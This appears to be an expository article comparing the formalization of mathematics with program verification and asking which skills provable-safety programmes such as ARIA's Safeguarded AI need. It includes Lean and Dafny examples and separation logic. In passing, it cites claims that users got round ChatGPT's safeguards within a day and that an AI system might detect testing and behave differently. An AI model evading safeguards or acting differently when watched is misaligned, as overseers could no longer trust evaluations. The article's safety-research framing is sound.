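# Formalizing mathematics and verifying software: which skills provable AI safety needs

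## The two kinds of proof and the parts of a provably safe system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a chip or another engineered system behaves as a written description requires, with a computer checking every step. Formalized mathematics applies the same checking to ordinary mathematics, with people writing definitions, statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a machine to follow. The two fields developed alongside each other and share some software, but they draw on different people and reward different things. Both now interest AI safety researchers, some of whom want advanced AI systems to carry mathematical guarantees of safety. Such guarantees would take a great deal of work from people who can write machine-checked proofs, and researchers disagree about whether this work needs people who formalize mathematics or people who verify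 programs.

### Proofs that a machine checks

A proof in a journal leaves out the steps that a competent reader can supply. In a machine-checked proof each step follows by an explicit rule, and a program confirms that it does. Here is a complete one, in the language Lean, for the fact that the order of addition makes no difference:

`theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

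Everything before `:=` is the claim, which is about any natural numbers a and b. Everything after it is the proof, which here cites a lemma from Lean's library. If the author cites a lemma about multiplication instead, Lean rejects the line.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that people or AI systems use to build proofs and check them. Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Isabelle are two others. A proof assistant contains a lot of code, including procedures that search for proofs, but only one small part, the kernel, has to be correct for a finished proof to be trusted. In the line above, the author could have written `by omega` instead of the lemma. That command runs a search procedure for simple arithmetic, which builds a full proof and passes it to the kernel. The kernel checks this proof exactly as it would check one typed by hand, so a bug in the search procedure may waste the author's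 time but cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

The same holds when a language model does the searching, which is why AI safety researchers care about kernels. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes this asymmetry as the foundation of the field and concludes that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author meant. It also doesn't check the compiler that later translates a verified program, or the hardware that runs it. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold.

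For a program, the statement to prove is a specification, a formal account of what the program must do or must never do. For example, a specification for a function that returns the larger of two integers a and b must require that the result r is at least a, is at least b, and equals one of them. Without the last condition, a function returning |a| + |b| would also satisfy the specification.

Many people who verify programs leave most of the proving to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. For instance, a solver can establish that no whole numbers x and y satisfy x > 3, y > 1 and x + y < 6, though the fractions 3.5 and 1.5 do. To prove a program correct, a tool has the solver look for a counterexample. Suppose the function above returns a when a > b, and b otherwise. For the case a > b, the solver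 looks for integers that satisfy a > b but break the specification, for example by making a smaller than b. None exist, so this branch is correct for all the infinitely many pairs it covers. The same method proves the other branch correct. If the programmer had typed a < b by mistake, the solver would return a pair such as 1 and 2, for which the function gives the wrong answer.

Dafny and Verus are auto-active verifiers, tools in which the programmer writes annotations and an SMT solver does most of the proving. The annotations include loop invariants, which state what stays true on every pass through a loop. An SMT solver is a large program, and unless it also produces a certificate that a small checker can examine, it becomes part of the trusted base.

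Mathematicians, many of them university researchers and students, do much of the formalizing of mathematics, along with computer scientists interested in the problem. Their best-known shared project is Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics for Lean. Most people who verify programs come from computer science. They include researchers in programming languages and operating systems, and engineers at companies whose business depends on cryptography or other code that must not fail. Some use auto-active verifiers, and others reason about shared memory in separation logic, often inside a proof assistant. Because people who formalize mathematics also use proof assistants, you can't tell which group someone belongs to from the tool they use. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues used Rocq to prove the C compiler CompCert correct, and Georges Gonthier used it to formalize the four-colour theorem.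 Lean, which Mathlib uses, is also one of three languages, with Dafny and Verus, in a benchmark that ARIA cites for AI systems that write verified programs.

### What provable safety asks people to build

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) is a position paper that named and defined a family of proposals that had been circulating separately. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They start from the limits of testing. A red team, which attacks a system to find its faults, can always miss one. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave accordingly. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers to show that any AI system that could do great harm is safe, to a standard at least as strict as the one for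 aircraft or nuclear plants.

By their definition, a Guaranteed Safe AI system is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's environment responds to what the system does. It has to cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where that is feasible, err on the side of assuming too many possible effects.
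- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- A **verifier** establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Its output may be a formal proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that provably converges as computing time grows.

The proof is relative to a world model because safety usually concerns outcomes, and without such a model a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. One could prove without a world model that a drug-design program never proposes a molecule from a forbidden list, but proving that its molecules poison nobody requires a mathematical account of human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect theory of physics would not supply that account on its own.

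They also show in a footnote how errors in the model weaken the guarantee that a correct proof provides. Suppose a proof covers n steps of operation, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% after 100 steps and about 37% after 1,000. Raising these figures requires a more accurate model, because a better proof would leave ε unchanged.

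Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Component | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | No model; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have audited in full (level 3) | A specification that holds in every possible world, which makes a model unnecessary |
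| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties (level 3) | A complete encoding of what humans want, in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that make the system fail (level 4) | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, where the method at least gives a figure for how much of the system's behaviour it has checked. They think level 9 is enough for formal proofs. They note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, and if people can read the checker, nobody has to read the proof itself.

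Two examples from Dalrymple and colleagues show how unevenly the work can be divided. In one, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The specification requires that the new program do the same thing as the old one and lack certain kinds of security hole. The world model contains only constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can and cannot do. Anyone who has verified software would find the whole task familiar, although Dalrymple and colleagues say researchers have solved only simple cases of it.

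In the other example, the AI system drives a car. The specification is a "rulebook" of rules ranked by priority, plus a smaller core of rules that a backup system must follow when the car leaves the conditions its designers planned for. The world model has to describe other vehicles, the road, the weather, the car's own components and people's behaviour. Experts would write parts of the model, other parts would come from data, and onboard monitors would check whether its assumptions still hold. Very few people who verify programs have had to write a model like this.

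Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. A model can include its own uncertainty, they argue, and it need not predict people exactly, because it can allow a set of possible human behaviours and the system can be required to be safe under every one. They add that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate models of the world must be possible.

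This last argument seems weaker than the others. A model inside a neural network that is good enough for planning may still be impossible for a human to audit, and the paper concedes that there may be a trade-off between a model's accuracy and its intelligibility. The point about explicit assumptions is sound, but it shows only that the assumptions are there, not how many people could write them down correctly or at what cost.

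The paper acknowledges that verifying even simple properties of software with strong guarantees takes "highly specialised cognitive labour", which it proposes to automate. It sketches a training loop based on earlier work by Christian Szegedy, one of its authors. One model translates the mathematical and computer science literature into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and each success becomes training data. Under this plan, the growth of formalized mathematics would help verify AI systems, which is one reason the choice between the two groups is not simple.

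### Verified code as a fourth product

The definition of Guaranteed Safe AI does not specify how the AI system is produced. If the system is a large neural network, proving anything interesting about it is very hard. One workaround is to have the network write an ordinary program, prove the program correct, and deploy it in place of the network. Verified AI-generated code then becomes a fourth thing to build, alongside the world model, the specification and the verifier.

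*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, includes "verifiable program synthesis" among the world's research priorities for AI safety, as one of several routes to systems that are safe by design. This means turning part of what a machine-learning system has learned into formally verified code. The paper also notes that the method limits what the resulting system can do, since only some of what a system has learned can be written as code. A physicist who has discovered an algorithm for steering a rocket can usually program it, but she cannot program whatever her brain does when she recognises her mother. Perception is therefore likely to stay outside the verified part.

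A more direct route is vericoding, in which an AI system writes code from a formal specification, together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider using both routes to replace neural networks, or key modules of them, with software that people can verify. Song and colleagues want proofs for the code an AI system writes, and also for the scaffolding that connects the model to its tools and the measures that contain it.

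The consensus document records what researchers think is worth pursuing and makes only cautious claims about what they can already do. Formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that no current method could give strong assurance about the behaviour of a frontier AI system as a whole. They also distinguish verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?). Even a flawless proof provides only verification.

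### ARIA's programme and its changes of direction

The British government has funded work on these ideas through ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59m. David Dalrymple, first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, launched the programme and was its first director. Its original thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI's output through only with a verifiable guarantee.

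ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The scaffolding area would produce languages for world models and specifications, and software to store them and check proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list has 22 theory teams, mostly in category theory, probability and related mathematics. A machine-learning area would train AI systems to use the scaffolding. An applications area would test the results on problems such as balancing energy networks, planning clinical trials and running telecommunications networks.

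The machine-learning area never got past the proposal stage. According to the archive of funding calls in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA (2025) then invited bids, due by 1 October 2025, for a single £18m grant to a non-profit entity, but made no award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway. When he told colleagues that the agency would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop. The chief executive agreed, and the £18m went to tooling.

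ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of the applications area, which would have funded cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Projects from the first phase continue to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to the public than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that developers might hold back powerful models with dangerous uses, an assumption ARIA says events have proved false.

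Dalrymple then became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, took over as director. Her revised thesis appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributes the change partly to the pace of AI progress. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. She divides the work into tooling and applications. Tooling, which was fully funded by then, covers theory, infrastructure for AI agents that produce proofs in bulk, ways for people to steer and review that work, and related social and institutional questions. Applications begin with cybersecurity and are meant to move on to hardware and physical systems as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027.

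The case for starting with cybersecurity is that its world model is small. ARIA restricts the claim to attacks that consist of sending bits to running code. Such an attacker wins by driving a program into a state that its designers did not intend, so if engineers specify the permitted behaviour and prove that the code stays within it, the attacker cannot reach such a state. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attack by red teams on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter. But verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA, which hopes that AI will reduce the effort.

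The restriction excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the attacks still in scope account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of the damage to other defences.

ARIA's May 2026 call offered £20m in total. ARIA planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams", at roughly £2.5–3.5m each, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and one "Red Team" to attack the results. Work runs in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify, one for the attack, and one to review the findings and choose the next target. The Red Team in effect tests everything that the kernel does not check. ARIA's reason for including it is that the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real path of attack, and assumptions in the trusted base may fail once the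 software is in use.

Applications closed on 1 July 2026, and by October ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned in its call. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight grants at the bottom of the advertised range would use the whole £20m, so ARIA has presumably added money or made some grants smaller. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice advertises a further round for Blue Teams on the same terms, which opened on 4 September with a cut-off of 31 October, and ARIA now reviews proposals in quarterly batches.

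These changes have altered whom the programme needs. Its theory teams are still largely mathematicians, who are developing languages for modelling almost any system. But its first demonstrations will be verified software, the traditional work of specialists in program verification, and the physical applications that would have needed elaborate world models now have the lowest priority. A programme with different priorities, or the same programme in three years, might hire quite differently. It therefore makes more sense to ask separately which skills are needed for a world model, a specification, a verifier, and a piece of verified AI-generated code.

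## What formalizing mathematics and verifying programs each involve

Formalizing mathematics and verifying programs both involve writing a formal statement and getting a machine to accept a proof of it. They differ in where the statement comes from. A mathematician who adds to a library chooses how to state a known fact so that later proofs can use it. Someone who verifies a program starts from code that has to run, and needs statements that match what the code does on real hardware.

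### Adding a theorem to Mathlib

Mathlib dates from 2017, when most of Lean's core library became a separate project. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), written by the project's community, reports that it grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in its first two years, with 73 contributors and 11 maintainers. The library passed two million lines on 28 October 2025. Van Doorn (2025) announced this on the community's chat server in *2 million*, and a colleague replied that he had heard more than 300,000 of the lines were blank. A June 2026 talk on Lean's website lists over 270,000 theorems and more than 750 contributors. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) gives the August totals as 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors, and notes that software generates many of these entries automatically.

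Massot (2021), in *Why formalize mathematics?*, uses Lean to prove a result from a first course in analysis, much as a textbook would. The result is that if a function f is continuous at x₀ and a sequence u converges to x₀, then the sequence f(u(n)) converges to f(x₀). He fixes a tolerance ε. By continuity, there is a distance δ such that f(x) is within ε of f(x₀) whenever x is within δ of x₀. By convergence, there is a number N such that u(n) is within δ of x₀ from N onwards. So f(u(n)) is within ε of f(x₀) from N onwards, which proves the result. After each step, Lean displays all the current objects and assumptions and what remains to prove, which a reader of a paper proof has to keep track of alone.

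This would be fine as a student exercise but a poor addition to a library, because the same argument works for many other limits. A quantity can approach a point from both sides, from the left, from the right, or without ever reaching it, and it can also tend to infinity or minus infinity, which makes six kinds of movement. A lemma about applying one function after another involves three moving quantities, so it has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions. On paper, authors prove one or two and leave the rest to the reader. A formal library has to contain every version that anyone uses, and Massot counts thousands across the elementary lemmas about limits.

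Mathlib avoids the repetition with a single definition based on filters, which the Bourbaki group introduced about thirty years before the first proof assistants. A filter is a collection of sets that count as "large" for some purpose. The whole space is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large. When the input approaches a point a, the large sets are those that contain every point within some distance of a. When it approaches infinity, they are the sets that contain every number beyond some N. A function f tends to a filter G along a filter F if, for every set S in G, the inputs that f sends into S form a set in F.

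If F is the filter at infinity and G is the filter of sets around x₀, the definition requires that, for every distance ε > 0, there is some N such that u(n) is within ε of x₀ for all n beyond N. This is the textbook definition of a convergent sequence, and other choices of F and G give the other kinds of limit.

The composition lemma now needs only one short proof. Suppose f tends to G along F, and g tends to H along G. Take any set S in H. The points that g sends into S form a set in G, so the points that f sends into that set form a set in F. These are exactly the points that "f, then g" sends into S, which completes the proof. It covers all 216 versions, and the fact about sequences becomes a one-line application:

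```
example (f : ℝ → ℝ) (u : ℕ → ℝ) (x₀ : ℝ)
    (hf : Tendsto f (𝓝 x₀) (𝓝 (f x₀)))
    (hu : Tendsto u atTop (𝓝 x₀)) :
    Tendsto (f ∘ u) atTop (𝓝 (f x₀)) := hf.comp hu
```

Here `𝓝 x₀` is the filter of sets around x₀, `atTop` is the filter at infinity, and `hf.comp hu` applies the composition lemma. Massot notes that mathematicians never widely took up filters after Bourbaki introduced them. New contributors therefore have to learn to state facts they already know in terms of filters.

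Contributors apply the same preference for generality throughout Mathlib. According to the Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, the library's calculus works over the p-adic numbers as well as the real ones, its algebraic geometry works over any commutative ring, and its manifolds can have infinitely many dimensions. Contributors also try to drop every hypothesis that a proof doesn't need, because anyone who later applies the theorem has to prove that each hypothesis holds in their own case.

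A new definition also has to fit into a hierarchy of structures. A semigroup is a set with an associative operation, a monoid is a semigroup with a neutral element, and a group is a monoid with inverses, so a theorem about semigroups also applies to monoids and groups. When someone uses such a theorem to rearrange a product of real numbers, Lean searches the hierarchy for a proof that the real numbers form a semigroup under multiplication. If the search can reach the same structure by two routes, the results must agree in a way that Lean can check with little computation. Otherwise, steps that look obvious will fail.

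How the hierarchy is arranged also affects speed. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes structures that have both an algebraic operation and a compatible ordering. Mathlib used to have a separate class for each combination, such as ordered monoids, linearly ordered monoids, ordered groups and linearly ordered groups. Each new kind of algebra needed a class for every kind of order, and Lean had to search them all. Yuyang Zhao rebuilt this part, without changing the underlying mathematics, so that theorems list the algebra, the order and their compatibility as separate assumptions. Lean then spent 20% less time on such searches, and the whole library compiled 6% faster.

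Before proving a result, a contributor has to check whether Mathlib already contains it. The Lean Community's *Pull Request Review Guide* explains that the library has vector spaces and group homomorphisms under the names `Module` and `MonoidHom`, though newcomers often ask why they are missing. A vector space is a module over a field, and a monoid homomorphism between groups also preserves inverses. The command `exact?` helps by searching for a lemma that proves the current goal.

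Sometimes the missing piece is a small fact that mathematicians use without comment, which Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) call a folklore lemma in *MathlibLemma*. They recall that when Terence Tao led the formalization of a result in combinatorics, the interesting parts went fairly smoothly and the obvious technical steps took longest. Liu and colleagues had language models read Mathlib's files, propose missing lemmas and try to prove them. Lean accepted 4,028 non-trivial statements as well formed, and 1,506 proofs passed its checks. Mathlib has since added a small, hand-picked set. The researchers judged 78% of a sample of the unproved statements mathematically sound, so Lean can accept a statement as well formed even when the mathematics is wrong.

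Once the proof is ready, the contributor opens a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can comment on before it enters the library. Rothgang counts 60 official reviewers, 28 of whom are maintainers who can accept changes. Baanen and colleagues found about 1,500 pull requests open in mid-2025. They also found that, over the previous year, a reviewer had endorsed about one in three accepted changes before a maintainer approved them.

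Lean has already checked the proof before review, so reviewers ask whether the result is in the right file, whether a more general version exists, and whether a new definition comes with enough basic lemmas that nobody will need to unfold it. The Lean Community's guide labels the question of whether a definition is the best way to formalize a concept "very difficult!" In one of its examples, a contributor had proved a result by treating four cases separately. A reviewer asked whether an existing lemma could be used instead, and the new proof took three lines.

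Reviewers also look for statements that Lean accepts but that don't mean what a mathematician would expect. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they intended. Baanen and colleagues describe a prototype linter (a program that scans code for common mistakes) that warns about such subtractions.

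The work continues after a theorem enters the library, because the maintainers promise to keep accepted code working indefinitely. Their slogan is "zero `sorry`s is a starting point, not an end point", where `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A new version of Lean comes out every month, and any change to the library may break proofs elsewhere in it. The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 was a much bigger job. The community rewrote about a million lines in ten months and left more than 5,000 notes about awkward spots, about 1,500 of which remained in 2025.

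Large projects usually start outside Mathlib, and they can draw on people with little knowledge of the subject. Rothgang describes the formalization of Carleson's theorem, a famously hard result about Fourier series. The project's 28 contributors included many undergraduates and people who were not analysts. The organisers broke a detailed written proof into small, precise statements, and the contributors worked from these to produce 35,000 to 40,000 lines of Lean. Lean checked every piece, so nobody had to take a contributor's work on trust.

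AI systems have recently taken over much of the proving. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), published in November 2026, gives instructions that let anyone who subscribes to a frontier model verify their own papers. The same month, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, more than eight times the size of Mathlib. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

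Such output may not be useful as a library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think the 13 million lines in which Claude verified Fermat's Last Theorem over 11 days probably have little ongoing value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem and few people will build on the code. They also describe a sphere-packing project whose members tried to clean up a large AI-generated formalization but found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues build libraries themselves, so they would be expected to value reusable code, but the sphere-packing team did try to work with the generated code before discarding it.

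They make an exception for results that were in doubt. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but the formal version gave people a reason to believe the result. Proofs about software are more like this, because people want them mainly to find out whether a program is correct. A clumsy proof is as good for that as an elegant one, at least until someone changes the program.

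### Proving a program correct

In 1969, Tony Hoare set out the standard way of reasoning about programs. A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, means that if condition P holds before program C runs, then Q holds when C finishes. P is the precondition, which the caller must ensure, and Q is the postcondition, which the program must establish. For example, {x > 3} x := x + 1 {x > 4} is a valid triple. Checking it means substituting x + 1 for x in the postcondition, which gives x + 1 > 4, and confirming that this follows from x > 3. The same method works for a sequence of assignments, starting from the last and moving backwards.

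Loops need something more, because nobody can say in advance how many times a loop will run. The programmer has to supply the loop invariant, which must be true before the loop starts and still be true after each pass. Binary search is the usual example. It looks for a value in a sorted array by checking the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. Here it is in Dafny:

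```
method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo ==> a[i] < key
    invariant forall i :: hi <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] > key
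    decreases hi - lo
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if a[mid] > key { hi := mid; }
    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array is sorted. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions. If the method returns an index, the key is at that index, and if it returns a negative number, the key is not in the array. The invariants record what the search has established so far, which is that everything before `lo` is too small and everything from `hi` onwards is too big.

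A search for 13 in the array 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, 23, whose positions run from 0 to 5, starts with `lo` at 0, `hi` at 6 and `mid` at 3. The element at position 3 is 12, which is too small, so `lo` becomes 4. Next `mid` is 5, the element is 23, and `hi` becomes 5. Then `mid` is 4, the element is 16, and `hi` becomes 4. Now `lo` equals `hi`, so the loop ends and the method returns −1.

A test can confirm that run, whereas Dafny proves the postconditions for every sorted array and every key. It turns the method and its annotations into logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to an SMT solver. The solver is usually Z3, which Leonardo de Moura helped create at Microsoft before he started Lean.

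At the start, no positions lie before `lo` or from `hi` onwards, so the invariants hold trivially. Suppose a pass finds that a[mid] is less than the key and sets `lo` to `mid + 1`. To break the second invariant, the solver would have to find a position i ≤ mid with a[i] ≥ key. No such position exists, because a[mid] is less than the key and, since the array is sorted, every earlier value is at most a[mid]. The case where `hi` moves is similar. When the loop ends, `lo` and `hi` are equal, so every position lies either before `lo` or from `hi` onwards, and by the invariants none of them holds the key.

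The solver also has to show that `a[mid]` always exists, which follows because `mid` is at least `lo` and less than `hi`. Finally, it has to show that the loop stops. For this, the programmer names a quantity, here `hi - lo`, that gets smaller on every pass and cannot fall below zero. If the programmer had written `lo := mid`, a search with `lo` at 3 and `hi` at 4 would compute `mid` as 3 and loop forever. Dafny would report that the quantity might not decrease.

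Much of the skill lies in finding the invariants, which means working out why the code is correct and writing down enough of the reason for Dafny to verify it. After a loop, Dafny discards all information about the variables that the loop changes, except for the invariants and the fact that the loop condition has failed. Without the third invariant, the solver would have no information about the elements from `hi` onwards, and Dafny would reject a correct program.

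The postconditions need as much care. With only the first, a method that always returned −1 would pass. A method that wrote the key into position 0 and then returned 0 would satisfy both, but Dafny rejects it because a method may change an existing array only if a `modifies` clause lists it, and this one has no such clause.

### Numbers that run out

The proof above is about integers of any size, which Dafny's `int` type provides. Most programs use fixed-size integers because hardware handles them quickly. A signed 32-bit integer goes up to 2,147,483,647, and in many languages a larger result wraps round to the negative end of the range.

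Suppose `lo` is 1,500,000,000 and `hi` is 1,600,000,000. The midpoint, 1,550,000,000, fits in a signed 32-bit integer, but the sum, 3,100,000,000, does not. The sum wraps round to 3,100,000,000 − 2³² = −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, so the program tries to read an array element at a negative position. In an array of 1.6 billion elements, any search that moved right would fail this way on its second pass, because `lo` would be 800,000,001 and the sum would exceed 2.4 billion. Java's standard library contained this bug for about nine years, until 2006.

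The usual fix is to compute `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`. Over the integers this gives the same result as `(lo + hi) / 2`, but no intermediate value exceeds `hi`. A mathematician could prove the two expressions equal in one line of Lean, but the theorem would leave out the only difference that matters to the program, which is the size of the intermediate values.

Verus makes this mistake hard to make. Running code uses machine integer types, and unbounded integers appear only in specifications and proofs. Verus requires a proof that the result of every addition in running code fits in its type. Given `(lo + hi) / 2`, it reports a possible overflow unless the programmer can prove that the array is short enough. Dafny can do the same if the programmer chooses to declare a 32-bit integer type.

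Real numbers cause similar trouble because computers approximate them with floating-point numbers, which are rounded. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to published statistics, and its proofs assume the noise has a precise mathematical form. The June 2026 talk on Lean's website describes an attack by Ilya Mironov that broke this protection by exploiting floating-point rounding, which made the noise differ from what the proofs assumed.

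Mathlib's contributors, by contrast, make "almost no effort to have computable definitions", according to *Mathlib's values*. The library's real numbers are meant for reasoning, and no processor can store them. This suits mathematics, but someone who moves from Mathlib to software has to get used to checking at every step which numbers the program actually uses.

### Memory that other code can change

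Binary search only reads its array. Programs that write to memory raise a further problem, because two names may refer to the same place. Suppose a program stores 1 in the cell at address x and 2 in the cell at address y, then reads the cell at x. It gets 1, or 2 if x and y are the same address. In ordinary Hoare logic, a proof about many cells has to state that all of them are distinct, which for a hundred cells means 4,950 conditions, one for each pair.

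Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds this information into its notation. The points-to assertion x ↦ a means that the cell at address x exists and holds the value a. It also gives permission to use that cell, and a program may access only the cells its precondition permits. The separating conjunction P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold for separate parts of memory, so x ↦ a ∗ y ↦ b implies that x and y are different addresses.

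Here is a program that swaps the contents of two cells, where `*x` means the contents of the cell at x:

```
{ x ↦ a ∗ y ↦ b }
t := *x
u := *y
{ x ↦ a ∗ y ↦ b, and t = a, u = b }
*x := u
{ x ↦ b ∗ y ↦ b, and t = a }
*y := t
{ x ↦ b ∗ y ↦ a }
```

The rule for writing to memory, {x ↦ a} \*x := v {x ↦ v}, mentions only one cell. Each write above happens with another cell present, and the frame rule accounts for that cell. If {P} C {Q} holds, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R} holds for any R about separate memory, provided C does not assign to a variable that R mentions. R is y ↦ b in the first write and x ↦ b in the second.

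The frame rule matters more when the swap is part of a larger program. If the program also uses a cell z holding c, the rule shows that the swap takes {x ↦ a ∗ y ↦ b ∗ z ↦ c} to {x ↦ b ∗ y ↦ a ∗ z ↦ c} without a new proof of the swap, and the same is true for a million extra cells. People can therefore prove each function once, in terms of the memory it uses, and rely on the result everywhere. Dafny methods instead list what they may change in `modifies` clauses, and programmers state where necessary that two objects are distinct.

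Verus verifies programs written in Rust, and Rust's compiler already enforces much of what separation logic expresses. Every value in Rust has one owner, which can lend it to any number of readers or to a single writer, but not to both at once. If a function takes two references it can write through, the compiler rejects any call that passes the same variable for both. The specification of a swap in Verus therefore only has to state that x ends with y's old value and y ends with x's. The proof needs no points-to assertions or frame rule, because the compiler has already ensured that the two references point to different variables.

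These savings stop at `unsafe` Rust, where programmers handle raw memory addresses and the compiler no longer checks ownership. According to the June 2026 talk, such code accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem. Verus verifies it using permission objects, which work like points-to assertions. These objects exist only in the proof, and because Rust's ownership rules apply to them, two pieces of code cannot hold the same write permission.

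F*, a language from Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria, sits between auto-active verifiers and proof assistants. Programmers put specifications into types. The type `x:int{x > 0}`, for example, contains only the positive integers, and an SMT solver checks that each value a program gives this type is positive. When the solver fails, the programmer can build the proof by hand with tactics, as in Lean. Researchers used F* to write HACL\*, a library of verified cryptography, parts of which run in Firefox and the Linux kernel. For programs with shared memory, F* now has an embedded language, Pulse, based on separation logic.

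Concurrent programs, in which several threads run at once, are harder still. Separation logic handles threads that use separate memory by giving each one its own part, but threads that share memory need a more elaborate proof. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0, using an instruction that no other thread can interrupt. The final value should be 2, but the proof for one thread can't assume a particular value for the counter, because the other thread may have just changed it. The standard proof introduces two variables that exist only in the proof, c₁ and c₂, for what each thread has added so far. Only thread 1 may change c₁, only thread 2 may change c₂, and the counter must always equal c₁ + c₂. When both threads have finished, c₁ and c₂ are both 1, so the counter is 2.

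Iris is a framework for making arguments like this one, and much subtler ones, in the proof assistant Rocq. Ralf Jung and colleagues used it to prove that the ownership rules in a core model of Rust prevent memory errors, even when certain standard libraries use unsafe code internally. Iris proofs consist of lemmas and tactics, and Rocq's kernel checks the result. An Iris user's daily work is therefore much like a Mathlib contributor's, except that the proofs are about threads and memory cells.

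### Why a small edit can break a finished proof

Programs change constantly, so their proofs need updating. With SMT solvers, even an unrelated edit can make a proof fail. De Moura had this problem with Z3. According to the June 2026 talk, Z3 found thousands of defects in Microsoft's software, but proofs about whole programs were too brittle because minor edits to the code broke them. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proving with interactive proof.

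Solvers behave this way mostly because of assumptions that begin with "for all", such as the precondition of binary search, which covers every pair of positions in the array. A solver cannot try infinitely many pairs, so it applies the assumption only to terms that match a pattern. For example, when a[s] and a[t] both appear in the problem, it applies the assumption to s and t. Five such terms give 25 ordered pairs, and 50 give 2,500. Each line the programmer adds may introduce more terms, and the solver has to process the resulting facts whether or not they help.

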